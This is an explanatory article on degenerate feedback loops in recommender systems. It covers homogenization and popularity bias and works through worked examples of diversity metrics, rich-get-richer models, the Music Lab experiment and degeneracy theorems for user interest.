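# Degenerate feedback loops and homogenization in recommender systems

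## How a recommender comes to learn from behaviour it caused

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through, such as songs on a streaming service, products in an online shop or posts in a social feed. Most such systems use machine learning to predict what a person will click, play or buy from records of what people clicked, played and bought before. Many of those earlier actions were responses to recommendations, so the system trains partly on behaviour it helped cause. Researchers call this a feedback loop. Their two main worries about it are degeneracy, which in the mathematical theory means that a user's interest moves without limit away from where it began, and homogenization, in which different users come to consume more of the same items.

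### The parts of the loop

A recommender learns from a log of interactions. Some entries are explicit ratings, but most are implicit feedback, such as clicks, plays and purchases, which the system treats as signs of preference. A model trained on this log gives each item a score for each user. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write the score as s(u, i, c), the predicted value of recommending item i to user u in context c, which may include the time of day or the device. The system sorts the items by score and shows the top of the list. The feed code that the social network X released in January 2026 follows this pattern. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, it first collects candidate posts. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes how it then ranks them by the predicted probability that the user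 will engage with them.

The user then chooses an item, and the list is only one influence on the choice. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) models this with an adoption rate, η. A simulated user takes an item from the system's list of 20 with probability η, and otherwise picks from a separate pool of generally popular items, personal favourites and a few random unknowns. The share of new log entries that are responses to the system's lists therefore rises from none at η = 0 to all at η = 1.

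A recommender learns from behaviour it caused when it is retrained on users' responses to its recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues retrain their simulated systems once a month, but live systems can be updated much faster. *Monolith* (2022) describes a recommender that continues training on a stream of user actions after deployment. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a system of this kind that releases an updated model every 10 minutes, with a median delay of 45 minutes between a user's action and the arrival of a model trained on it. Recommendations shown in the evening can therefore reflect clicks on recommendations shown that afternoon.

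### Scores from other people's behaviour

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's tastes from the behaviour of others. Its older neighbourhood form looks for users with similar histories. In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a user called Peter likes three films, and the system finds three other people who liked the same ones. All three also liked *Forrest Gump* and two liked *Pulp Fiction*, so the system recommends *Forrest Gump* first and *Pulp Fiction* second. This method needs no information about plot or genre, but it depends on overlap between histories, and a film that few people have come across produces very little overlap, however good it is.

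Matrix factorization achieves the same result by compression. It starts from a large, mostly empty table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The method assigns each user u a short list of numbers, the vector p_u, and each item i a vector q_i of the same length, typically between 20 and 100 numbers. The score for a user and an item is the dot product of their vectors, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If the vectors had two dimensions that happened to track comedy and horror, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a film at (0.8, 0.3) would score 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, while the same user and a film at (0.2, 0.9) would score 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27. Training adjusts all the vectors until the scores fit the log. A click on the second film would pull the user's vector towards it and so raise that user's scores for similar films. De Pasquale and colleagues note that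 the now standard "two-tower" design keeps this geometry and uses neural networks to compute the two vectors.

### What a click records

A user clicks on an item only if they encounter it and want it. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) express this as an equation in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*. Let O be 1 if the user encountered the item and R be 1 if the item is relevant to them, with each 0 otherwise. The click is then Y = O × R, and its probability is the probability of exposure times the probability of relevance. In their setting, the system observes Y but not O or R.

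Suppose song A suits 30% of 1,000 users and song B suits 60%, but the current system shows A to 800 people and B to only 100. If exposure is unrelated to taste, A gets 240 clicks and B gets 60. A model fitted to raw clicks will rate A four times as highly as B, although twice as many people would like B. If the next round of recommendations, based on those ratings, shows A to 900 people and B to 50, the clicks come to 270 and 30. A's advantage has grown from 4:1 to 9:1, although no one's taste has changed. The model treats clicks on the songs it showed as a measure of preference, and treats the absence of a click as indifference, even though most of the people who did not click on B never saw it.

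A platform that records what it displayed can recover the 30% and the 60% by dividing clicks by displays. This only partly corrects the data, because users overlook much of what is on the screen and an item's position matters a great deal. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) models the effect of position by multiplying the value a user sees in an item by its rank to the power −0.8, so an item in tenth place counts for about 16% of what it would in first. Real systems also show an item mainly to people predicted to click on it, who are a poor sample of everyone else. The data therefore mix users' own preferences with the influence of past recommendations, a problem called algorithmic confounding. In the paper's simulations, retraining on such data made users behave more alike.

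### More than one kind of loop

Retraining is only one of the ways in which a recommendation can affect later recommendations. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five, according to the part of the process that a decision changes:

- **Sampling loop:** the set of people using the system changes, as when users who get poor results leave.
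- **Individual loop:** the person changes, as when a run of news articles shifts an opinion.
- **Feature loop:** the system's description of the person changes, for example a viewing history, whether or not the person's interests have moved.
- **ML model loop:** the decision determines which examples enter the training or test data.
- **Outcome loop:** the decision alters the result that the system was trying to predict. A lender who charges a risky borrower more interest makes default likelier.

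They simulated each loop separately for a single video on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one more interested in the video than the other. In the sampling version, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to each group's current share. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps. In the individual version, recommendations changed users' interests, which became polarized. In the feature version, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, and new click records gradually removed the error. A feedback loop is therefore not inherently harmful, and in engineering a "positive" loop is one that amplifies its input.

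The meaning of "loop" also varies from paper to paper. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) adopts the five-part classification but uses the plain term "feedback loop" only for the ML model loop. This usage leaves out changes in the users themselves, which are the subject of the theory of degeneracy.

### Four effects and how to measure them

Four possible consequences of the loop recur in the literature. Narrowing means that one person comes to see or consume a smaller range of items. Homogenization means that different people become more alike in what they see or consume. Concentration means that a few items take a larger share of all consumption. The fourth consequence, a change in what people want, is the hardest to establish because logs contain only behaviour. Chaney and colleagues hold each simulated user's preferences fixed, so their results concern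 behaviour alone. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) studies a shift in the system's representation of users' taste, which can change even when the taste itself does not.

Researchers usually measure homogenization with the Jaccard index, the number of items two people have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If one person played songs A, B and C and another played B, C and D, they share two of the four songs, so their index is 0.5. The average index over all pairs of users measures how similar consumption is across the population.

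Two common measures of concentration are the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl index. The Gini coefficient, in the form that Barlacchi and colleagues use, adds up the absolute differences in consumption over all ordered pairs of items and divides by 2n²m, where n is the number of items and m is the mean consumption per item. For four songs with 7, 1, 1 and 1 plays, the differences sum to 36 and the mean is 2.5, so the coefficient is 36/80 = 0.45. Equal plays would give 0. The Herfindahl index adds the squares of the items' shares. For the same songs it is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, compared with 0.25 for equal plays and 1 if one song had all the plays. Adding songs that nobody plays raises the Gini coefficient but doesn't change the Herfindahl index, so the two can give different results for a service that adds a lot of unheard music.

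Entropy measures the variety of one person's choices. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, compute it as −Σ s ln s, where s is the share of a person's listening that goes to each category. Someone who spends half their listening on news and a quarter each on comedy and music has an entropy of 1.04. Someone who keeps to one category has an entropy of 0, even with twenty different shows in that category. Barlacchi and colleagues apply the Gini coefficient to individuals too, but count only the items that the person has consumed, so a listener who alternates between two songs all year scores 0, the same as one who plays a thousand songs once each.

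The measures can move independently, as a world of four people and four songs shows.

| Who plays what | Entropy per person (over songs) | Average Jaccard | Gini of song totals | Herfindahl of song totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each plays only a personal favourite (A, B, C or D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All play A and B equally | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All play all four equally | 1.39 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
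| All play only A | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Holtz and colleagues use an example in which listeners switch from playing only their personal favourites to all playing songs A and B. It explains how a recommender could broaden each person's consumption and still concentrate the total. If everyone instead starts by playing all four songs, and a personalized system steers each person to a different favourite, every individual's consumption narrows as far as possible and the overlap between people disappears. The song totals stay even, so neither index of concentration changes.

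Personalization produced a milder version of this pattern on Spotify. In an experiment with 852,937 users who had never streamed a podcast there, Holtz and colleagues gave some users podcast recommendations based on their own music listening and others the most popular podcasts in their demographic group. Among those who went on to stream a podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower with personalization, while diversity across users was 5.96% higher. Personalization also drew in people who would otherwise have streamed nothing, so the two sets of streamers differ and the entropy figure is not a clean causal effect. The recommendations stayed fixed throughout the two-week test, so the experiment is evidence about personalization but doesn't show what repeated retraining would have added.

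### "Filter bubble" and "echo chamber"

The activist Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book of that name, where he warned that personalization would cut people off from views unlike their own. This differs from homogenization and is in one respect its opposite, since people in separate bubbles grow less alike. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) define a measure for each. They place every item on a numerical scale of genre, then compute inter-user diversity (the variance of users' average genres) and intra-user diversity (the average variance within a single user's consumption). Their filter bubble effect is inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity. Homogeneity is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of the two diversities, so it is high when both are low.

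If one listener on that scale plays items at −5 and −3 and another plays items at 3 and 5, inter-user diversity is 16 and intra-user diversity is 1. The filter bubble effect is 16 and homogeneity is about 0.06. If both play items at −1 and 1, the filter bubble effect drops to 0 and homogeneity rises to 1. Each listener's range is equally narrow in both cases, so evidence of narrowing alone is not enough to distinguish a filter bubble from homogenization.

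Few other authors use the terms this way. In *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020), a filter bubble is an overly narrow set of recommendations, and an echo chamber is a community that forms around shared opinions. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 144 articles, also applies "filter bubble" to individuals and "echo chamber" to groups, but notes that work on social media often uses the terms interchangeably. Some of the confusion is between disciplines. According to *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (2023), media scholars commonly say "echo chamber" where information-retrieval researchers say "filter bubble".

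*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes filter bubbles from echo chambers differently. Its distinction is the most useful one for studying loops because it separates what the system does from how the user reacts. A filter bubble is the recommender's selection of limited content to serve. An echo chamber is the reinforcement of a user's interest, upwards or downwards, by repeated exposure to an item or category. By this definition, a service that plays someone the same ten songs has created a filter bubble even if the listener's taste never changes. If the listener comes to love or loathe the songs, there is also an echo chamber, even though only one person is involved.

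## How small leads in popularity grow with each retraining

As Jiang and colleagues define it, an echo chamber forms when exposure changes a person's interest. A feedback loop can also form while everyone's taste stays the same, as it did with songs A and B, because exposure brings an item clicks, which bring it more exposure. Whether a small lead grows, persists or fades in such a loop depends on how steeply exposure rises with past clicks.

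### When a lead grows and when it only lasts

Suppose two songs are equally good, but by chance one has 51 clicks and the other 49. The system puts the song with more clicks in the top slot, which attracts 70% of new clicks. If the lead holds, 1,000 more clicks bring the totals to about 751 and 349, raising the leader's share from 51% to 68%. The trailing song could still catch up by chance, but the song that started with 51 clicks has a 91% chance of ending up permanently ahead.

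*Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (2019) covers systems of this kind, in which the next click depends only on the current order. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic prove that if higher-placed items gain clicks faster on average, the order eventually stops changing and each item's share settles at the click rate of its final position. Here the shares end at 70% and 30%, whether the early lead was two clicks or two hundred.

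A less appealing item that gets an early lead can keep it permanently when the advantage of a higher position is larger than the gap in appeal. In an example from Analytis and colleagues, an item's chance of a click is proportional to its appeal plus a bonus for its position. Two songs have appeals of 3 and 2, and the bonuses are 4 for first place and 1 for second. With the better song on top, clicks split 7 to 3. If the weaker song gets ahead early, they split 6 to 4 in its favour, and it can stay on top forever. If the bonuses were only 1 and 0.5, the weaker song in first place would get 3 clicks for every 3.5 that went to the better song, and the better song would eventually pass it for good.

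Suppose instead that each song's chance of the next click equals its share of past clicks. This is the Pólya urn, which Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923, according to *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018). After one more click, the leader's expected total is 51.51 out of 101, which is still 51%, and its expected share stays at 51% at every later step. The actual share typically drifts by about five percentage points in this example, then settles because each new click changes it less. Luck matters far more at the start. If both songs begin with one click, every final split between them is equally likely. Proportional exposure therefore preserves the effects of early luck, but on average it doesn't enlarge a lead.

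A more general rule makes the chance of the next click proportional to n^p, where n is the number of clicks an item already has. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) describes how the outcome depends on p. If p is below 1, the shares even out. If p is exactly 1, the process is the Pólya urn. If p is above 1, one item eventually receives every new click. With p = 2, the song with 51 clicks gets the next one with probability 2,601/5,002, or 52%. This is only slightly more than its 51% share, but the excess compounds as clicks accumulate.

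The threshold is 1 because of how the waits between clicks add up. In the proof, each song collects clicks independently, and the average wait for the next click is 1/n^p once a song has n clicks. With p = 2, the average waits have a finite sum (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on never exceeds 1.65), so a song would collect infinitely many clicks in a finite time. When the first song does so, the other has only a finite total. With p = 1, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit, so both songs keep getting clicks.

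One item can still take a long time to dominate. Oliveira shows that when p is above 1 and two items have many clicks between them, an item with 52% of those clicks will almost certainly never fall back to 51%. But the chance that the trailing item still holds a sizeable fraction after n clicks shrinks only in proportion to n^(1−p). With p = 1.5, a hundredfold increase in clicks cuts that chance to a tenth. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) gives a similar threshold for web search. When its measure of users' bias towards higher-ranked results exceeds 1, the ratio between two sites' chances of a click grows with each search.

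When a recommender ranks items and shows only the top few, exposure rises more than proportionally with score. If it shows 20 items, the item ranked 21st gets no exposure, however close its score is to the 20th. Within the list, if two otherwise identical items were ranked first and second, the position discount that Chaney and colleagues use would give the first 64% of their combined clicks. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that small differences in score would become large differences in visibility even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

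When recommendations are personalized, a song can be first on one person's list and absent from another's. A popular song's lead across the whole service therefore grows only if the model puts it on many people's lists.

### Why models favour popular items before any loop

Models often favor popular items from the first round of training, partly because they have little data on rare ones. Training normally penalizes large parameter values so that a few observations cannot produce an extreme score. In a simple version, the model multiplies an item's average evidence by n/(n + 10), where n is the number of observations. If the evidence for two songs averages 0.8, a song with 1,000 observations scores 0.79 and a song with five scores 0.27. This shrinkage is sensible, since five observations may be luck, but it ranks new and niche items low, where they have little chance of collecting the observations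 that would raise their scores.

A second reason is that matrix factorization compresses the data. Take four listeners and three songs. Two listeners have played A and B, one has played A and C, and the fourth has played only C. Singular value decomposition splits this table into layers, starting with the one that accounts for most of it. Each layer consists of one number per listener multiplied by one number per song, with a weight called its singular value. The song numbers in the first layer are 0.78 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.28 for C, while the songs have 3, 2 and 2 listeners. The first layer largely reflects popularity, since the two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.97, on a scale where 1 means exact proportion and 0 means no relation.

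A factorization with one number for each listener and one for each song, fitted to the whole table by least squares, keeps only that first layer. The fourth listener's scores are as follows.

| Layers kept | Song A | Song B | Song C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.22 | −0.24 | 0.88 |
| 3 (the full table) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With one layer, the song this person actually plays ranks last and the most popular song ranks first. A second layer is enough to rank C first.

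*How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in full-sized models. In a plain matrix factorization and two graph neural networks, each trained on three datasets, the cosine similarity between popularity and the leading item vector was about 0.99 in almost every case. Real models keep many layers, but two things give the leading layer extra weight. First, engineers limit the number of dimensions to save memory and avoid overfitting, and in the MovieLens film data, popular items made up more of the recommendations when the model had fewer dimensions. Second, training adjusts the model in small steps, which builds up the leading layer fastest, and many of the other layers were still far from their final strength when training ended.

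In data from the Chinese review site Douban, the most popular 20% of items accounted for 86.3% of interactions but filled 99.7% of a matrix factorization model's recommendation slots. The top 0.6% alone filled more than 63%. When Lin and colleagues penalized the largest singular value, popularity bias fell and recommendation quality improved in tests on seven datasets. This result supports their explanation more strongly than the correlation alone.

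The theory behind it is less general. Lin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the cosine similarity, assuming that popularity follows a power law in which the g-th most popular item receives interactions in proportion to g^−α. For α above 2, the bound is √((2 − ζ(α))/ζ(2α)), where ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ⋯. At α = 3 the bound is 0.89, but the second most popular item then has only an eighth as many interactions as the first.

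Lyubinin's *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (2025) drops the power law assumption, noting that other skewed distributions often fit real data better. One of the resulting bounds depends on μ, the sum of the squared item counts divided by the number of users. If μ is no larger than the second-largest squared singular value, the bound does not guarantee any alignment. In the four-listener example, μ is 4.25 and that squared singular value is 2, so the bound guarantees a similarity of at least 0.95. Popularity and the first layer thus match closely in the datasets that researchers have tested, but the match could be weaker in other data.

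Recommender systems push some users towards popular items more than others. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, measures this push with popularity lift, the percentage by which the recommended items are more popular than the items in a group's own histories. The study divides 3,000 users from each of three services into thirds by their taste for popular items.

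| Data and method | Least mainstream | Middle | Most mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, neighbourhood | 64% | 37% | 20% |
| Films, factorization | 57% | 37% | 22% |
| Anime, neighbourhood | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Anime, factorization | 87% | 35% | 13% |
| Music, neighbourhood | 52% | 82% | 80% |
| Music, factorization | 10% | 17% | 33% |

Every figure is positive, so both methods favored popular items more than everyone's past choices did. For films and anime, the gap was largest for people with niche tastes. Giving everybody the same popular list would also produce this pattern, because such a list is further from a niche history than from a mainstream one. The order is different for music. Kowald attributes this to the measure counting each artist once, even though listeners return to the same artists. On all three services, both methods made their largest prediction errors for the least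 mainstream third of users. These results come from a single round of training, before any recommendation had fed back into the data.

### Twenty rounds of simulated retraining

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* simulates the feedback loop, starting from 1,000,209 ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 MovieLens users. The researchers compared three methods: a neighbourhood method, a factorization method called BPR (Bayesian personalized ranking), and a plain list of the most popular films each user had not yet seen. In each round, they trained the method on 80% of the ratings and produced a list for every user. They then simulated each user choosing a film from the list, with a probability that fell exponentially with the film's rank. The simulated rating for that film was based on the user's average rating, the film's average rating and random noise. They added the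 new ratings to the data and ran the process for 20 rounds.

The average popularity of recommended items rose over the rounds with all three methods, most steeply with BPR. Aggregate diversity, measured as the share of the catalogue that appears on at least one person's list, fell most clearly with BPR, where it had started relatively high. Users' recorded mix of genres also moved steadily away from its starting point, although the simulation includes no change in their tastes.

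They also give a short derivation of why the loop amplifies. If the recommended films are more popular than the films in the existing data by θ, adding K accepted recommendations to D existing ratings raises the average popularity of the data by Kθ/(D + K). If each of the 6,040 users added one film, the first round would raise the average by 0.6% of θ. This small effect accumulates as long as the recommendations stay more popular than the data. The derivation shows how an existing bias toward popular films would spread, but it doesn't explain where the bias comes from. Shrinkage and compression explain its origin.

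The loop affected men and women differently. The data contain 4,331 men, who gave 75% of the ratings, and 1,709 women. Over the rounds, the two groups' genre profiles became much more alike, mostly because the women's changed. The women's profiles moved toward the initial average of the whole population, which men's ratings dominated, while the men's moved slightly away from it. Individual women's profiles also shifted further from their starting points than individual men's did.

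The researchers attribute this to women being the minority in the data. It may also be partly because the women had rated fewer films, an average of 144 each compared with 174 for the men, so the same number of added films changes a woman's profile more. Comparing the two groups cannot separate these causes because they differ in size, activity and taste. The simulation also leaves out films that people find for themselves (in Barlacchi and colleagues' terms, its adoption rate is 1), and including them could slow the effect.

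*Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a 2020 survey, cites several other simulations in which popular items became more popular and unpopular ones less so. But researchers seldom use such simulations to test their remedies. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* cites a count in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without updating the model, so they could not detect a bias that returns after retraining.

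### The Music Lab experiment

People can create cumulative advantage without any learned model. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) demonstrated this on a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the experiment ran the same market eight times.

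The experiment had two versions, with about 700 people in each world. The first listed the songs in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. The second listed them in a single column sorted by downloads. In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and a song's success varied more between worlds than chance differences between independent groups would explain. Both effects were stronger in the second version.

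Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. Quality limited the effect of luck, so the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. A later experiment, *Leading the Herd astray*, tested the effect of false popularity by inverting the true ranking of songs for 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

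Switching from the grid to the sorted column resembles switching from a neutral catalogue to a popularity ranking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of position. The new layout moved popular songs to the top and also made the counts more noticeable. Women also made up 36% of the first group of participants and 74% of the second, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had a substantial effect.

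The Music Lab experiment shows that when people can see what others chose, identical starting points can lead to different hits. It is weak evidence of how much a recommender adds, because everyone in a world saw the same counts, whereas a personalized system can send different people to different songs and so work against concentration. Evidence from Netflix suggests that better models can do this. Music Lab also had no model to retrain, and at least half of its participants listened to no more than one song.

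### When popularity is not a bias

Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed 123 papers for *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* and found no agreed definition of popularity bias. Some papers use the term for any emphasis on popular items, some for more emphasis than the items' popularity warrants, and some for the skew in the data itself. The survey uses "natural bias" for skew that exists before any recommendation, which can arise because a product is better, cheaper or more heavily advertised. It defines a system as having popularity bias when the system's focus on popular items limits its value or harms some of the people involved.

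That definition makes sense for a company deciding whether to intervene, but it cannot be computed from a log. A narrower definition, showing popular items more often than users' preferences warrant, is better for studying feedback loops because it distinguishes the two songs that started at 51 and 49 from a pair in which 70% of listeners prefer one. Both pairs could end up with the same click totals, but the system created the gap only in the first.

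*Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) analyses this confusion mathematically. In its model, a user's chance of selecting an item depends on the sum of the item's quality, popularity and position. A system that treats popularity as a stand-in for quality can keep making the same mistake indefinitely, so its total loss in user welfare grows in proportion to time. In general, a system cannot infer quality from users' selections, because a good item and a merely popular one can produce identical data. It can do so if what users see varies enough, which is one argument for deliberate exploration.

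*The few-get-richer* (2019) describes how ranking by clicks can also consistently favour items from a small class over similar items from a large one. Suppose 100 readers want local news and have two outlets, while another 100 want national news and have ten. Each local outlet gets about 50 clicks and each national one about 10. The local outlets rise to the top, where they also collect clicks from readers with no preference, although they are no better than the national ones.

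In other cases popularity is part of what people want. Tennenholtz and colleagues note that people may value a film or song more if they can discuss it with friends, and that a system that doesn't distinguish popularity from quality may then do reasonably well. The few user studies in the review by Klimashevskaia and colleagues also suggest that promoting obscure items can make recommendations less useful to people. In one with 20 participants, even a small shift towards less popular items quickly made the lists seem less useful. In another, 44 users of the music service Last.fm found the artists from a novelty-seeking method fresher but less relevant, and average relevance fell from 3.8 to 3.3 out of 5. In the largest, 382 people booked hotels on a simulated site. The unpersonalized list of the most popular hotels produced the highest satisfaction in low season, when every hotel had rooms,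 but a hybrid method did best in high season, when the popular hotels were typically full.

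## When repeated exposure drives a user's interest to extremes

Popular items can gain from a feedback loop even if no one's taste changes. Jiang and colleagues study loops in which seeing an item also makes a person want it more or less, which changes what they click and what the system shows them next. They work out when such a loop moves a person's interest far from where it began, and how the recommender's design affects the speed.

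### Measuring how far interest has moved

The model describes one user over a series of steps. At step t, the user's interest in each item a is a number μ_t(a), which is positive if they like the item and negative if they dislike it. An item can be a single song or a whole category, such as country music. The system shows the user a few items, and the user gives feedback c_t, such as a click or no click on each. The system uses this feedback to update its own model of the user. The user's interest also changes, to a new value μ_{t+1}(a) that can depend on the old interest, the items shown and the feedback.

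The distance between the user's current and original interests, written ‖μ_t − μ_0‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in interest in each item. If interest in one song rises from 0.2 to 3.2 and interest in another falls from −0.1 to −4.1, the changes are 3 and −4, and the distance is 5. Because the changes are squared, a fall in interest adds as much to the distance as a rise of the same size.

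Jiang and colleagues define two kinds of degeneracy, each of which must occur with probability 1:

- **Weak degeneracy:** lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞. The distance passes every level sooner or later, but it may come back down in between.
- **Strong degeneracy:** lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞. The distance passes every level and eventually stays above it.

The sequence of distances 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, ... is weakly degenerate because it eventually exceeds any bound, but it is not strongly degenerate because it keeps returning to zero. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, ... is both weakly and strongly degenerate.

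The analysis starts with a system that makes no choices and shows the same item at every step, to separate the user's part in the loop from the system's. Any change in the user's interest is then an echo chamber as the paper defines it.

### The linear case

In the simplest version, interest follows the rule μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b. The number k sets how strongly present interest feeds into the next change, and b is a constant push. If k is not zero, there is a resting point μ̄ = −b/k at which interest would stay put. Each showing multiplies the gap between interest and the resting point by 1 + k, so after t showings

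μ_t = μ̄ + (μ_0 − μ̄)(1 + k)^t.

Suppose k = 0.05, b = 0 and interest starts at 0.2. Fifty showings raise interest to 0.2 × 1.05^50, or about 2.3, and a hundred raise it to about 26. If k is −0.05 instead, fifty showings reduce interest to 0.015.

| Value of k | What repeated showings do to interest |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Drive it away from the resting point exponentially |
| Exactly 0 | Change it by b each time |
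| From −1 up to 0 | Bring it to the resting point without overshooting |
| Between −2 and −1 | Bring it to the resting point, with smaller and smaller overshoots |
| Exactly −2 | Flip it between two values forever |
| Below −2 | Flip it back and forth in ever larger swings |

Interest therefore settles when k lies between −2 and 0. When k is positive, interest rises if it starts above the resting point and falls if it starts below. If k = 0.05 and b = −0.02, the resting point is 0.4. After fifty showings, a user who starts at 0.5 reaches 1.5, while a user who starts at 0.2 falls to −1.9, although both liked the item at first.

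Jiang and colleagues classify the case of k below −2 as weak degeneracy. By their own definition it is strong, because the distance from the starting point goes to infinity even though interest keeps changing sign. This error has little practical importance, since few people's interest in an item would reverse and grow stronger every time they saw it. The more important question in practice is whether k is slightly above or slightly below zero for a given person and item, and only data on people could answer it.

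### What the two theorems require

People don't respond the same way every time, so the general version of the model includes randomness. Each time an item is shown, the user's interest in it changes by a random amount, and the probabilities of different changes depend only on the current level of interest.

Theorem 1 gives conditions for weak degeneracy. Interest must always have a chance of rising when it is at or above some threshold, and a chance of falling when it is at or below that threshold. A continuity condition keeps these chances from approaching zero within any bounded range of interest.

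The proof uses a band of interest from −B to B, with the threshold at zero. By the continuity condition, there is a small ε > 0 such that interest in the upper half of the band rises by at least ε with probability at least ε, and interest in the lower half falls by at least ε with the same minimum probability. A run of 1 + B/ε outward steps is enough to leave the band, and such a run has probability at least ε^(1 + B/ε). Because the user gets unlimited attempts, each with at least this chance of success, the probability of staying in the band forever is zero. This holds for every B, so interest eventually leaves every such band, however wide.

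The argument gives little information about how long the escape takes. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, it relies on a run of 11 steps that may have a probability of only 10^−11, so it is consistent with an escape that takes around a trillion showings.

Theorem 2 gives conditions for strong degeneracy by adding two to those of Theorem 1. No single step can exceed some fixed size, and once interest is far enough from zero, the average step must move it further from zero by at least some fixed amount. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity and doesn't return.

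By Theorem 1, a user's interest eventually gets as far from the middle as the proof requires. From there, the total outward push grows in proportion to the number of showings, while the random ups and downs largely cancel, so the chance that interest never returns to the middle is more than one half. If it does return, it eventually gets just as far out again, by Theorem 1. Since each return has a chance of less than one half, the chance of ten returns is less than 1 in 1,000, and the chance of endless returns is zero. With probability 1, the returns therefore stop and interest keeps moving outward.

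Theorem 1's conditions, which the paper calls "very mild", also cover users whose interest is stable in any ordinary sense. For example, a user's interest might halve at each showing and then change by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is the linear case with k = −0.5, plus noise. Theorem 1 applies because a normal distribution is unbounded, so there is always some chance of a step upward or downward. But the user's interest has no tendency to drift, and in the long run it is within 2.3 of zero about 95% of the time.

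The user still counts as weakly degenerate because rare, large nudges keep pushing their interest to new records. *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (Hartigan, 2013) proves that the largest of n values from a process of this kind grows roughly like its standard deviation times √(2 log n). For this user, that is about 6 after a million showings and 8.6 after a trillion. If nudges could never exceed 10 in either direction, interest could not climb past 20 and the user would no longer be degenerate, but nobody could detect the difference from the user's behaviour. Weak degeneracy is therefore poor evidence that exposure is pushing a user's interest in any direction. The worry about extremes concerns strong degeneracy, which depends on the average step pointing outward.

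The paper also covers a case with no randomness, in which a user's interest rises only when it exceeds a moving threshold. The threshold might rise, for example, as a user hears more of a genre and becomes pickier. If the threshold never moves by more than interest does, a user who starts above it stays above it. Their interest then keeps rising, and it goes to infinity unless the increases shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do.

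### Half the simulated items correct themselves

The paper's simulation uses a specific rule for clicks. The user clicks on an item with probability σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^−μ), which is 50% at an interest of 0, 55% at 0.2 and 91% at 2.3. Each item has a fixed number δ. A click changes interest in the item by δ, and a showing without a click changes it by −δ. The average change per showing is therefore

δσ(μ) − δ(1 − σ(μ)) = δ(2σ(μ) − 1).

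The term in brackets is positive when the user likes the item and negative when they dislike it. If δ is 0.01, both likes and dislikes grow stronger, and Theorem 2 applies. When interest starts near zero, luck can decide the direction. With repeated showings, interest that starts at 0.1 has about an 84% chance of growing ever stronger and a 16% chance of turning into ever stronger dislike. If it starts at 0.3, the chance that it grows ever stronger is 99.9%.

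If δ is −0.01 instead, a click lowers interest and a showing without a click raises it, as when someone tires of a song after playing it and wants it again after skipping it. Interest therefore tends to move back toward zero. In the long run it varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a return to 1 would be a ten-standard-deviation event.

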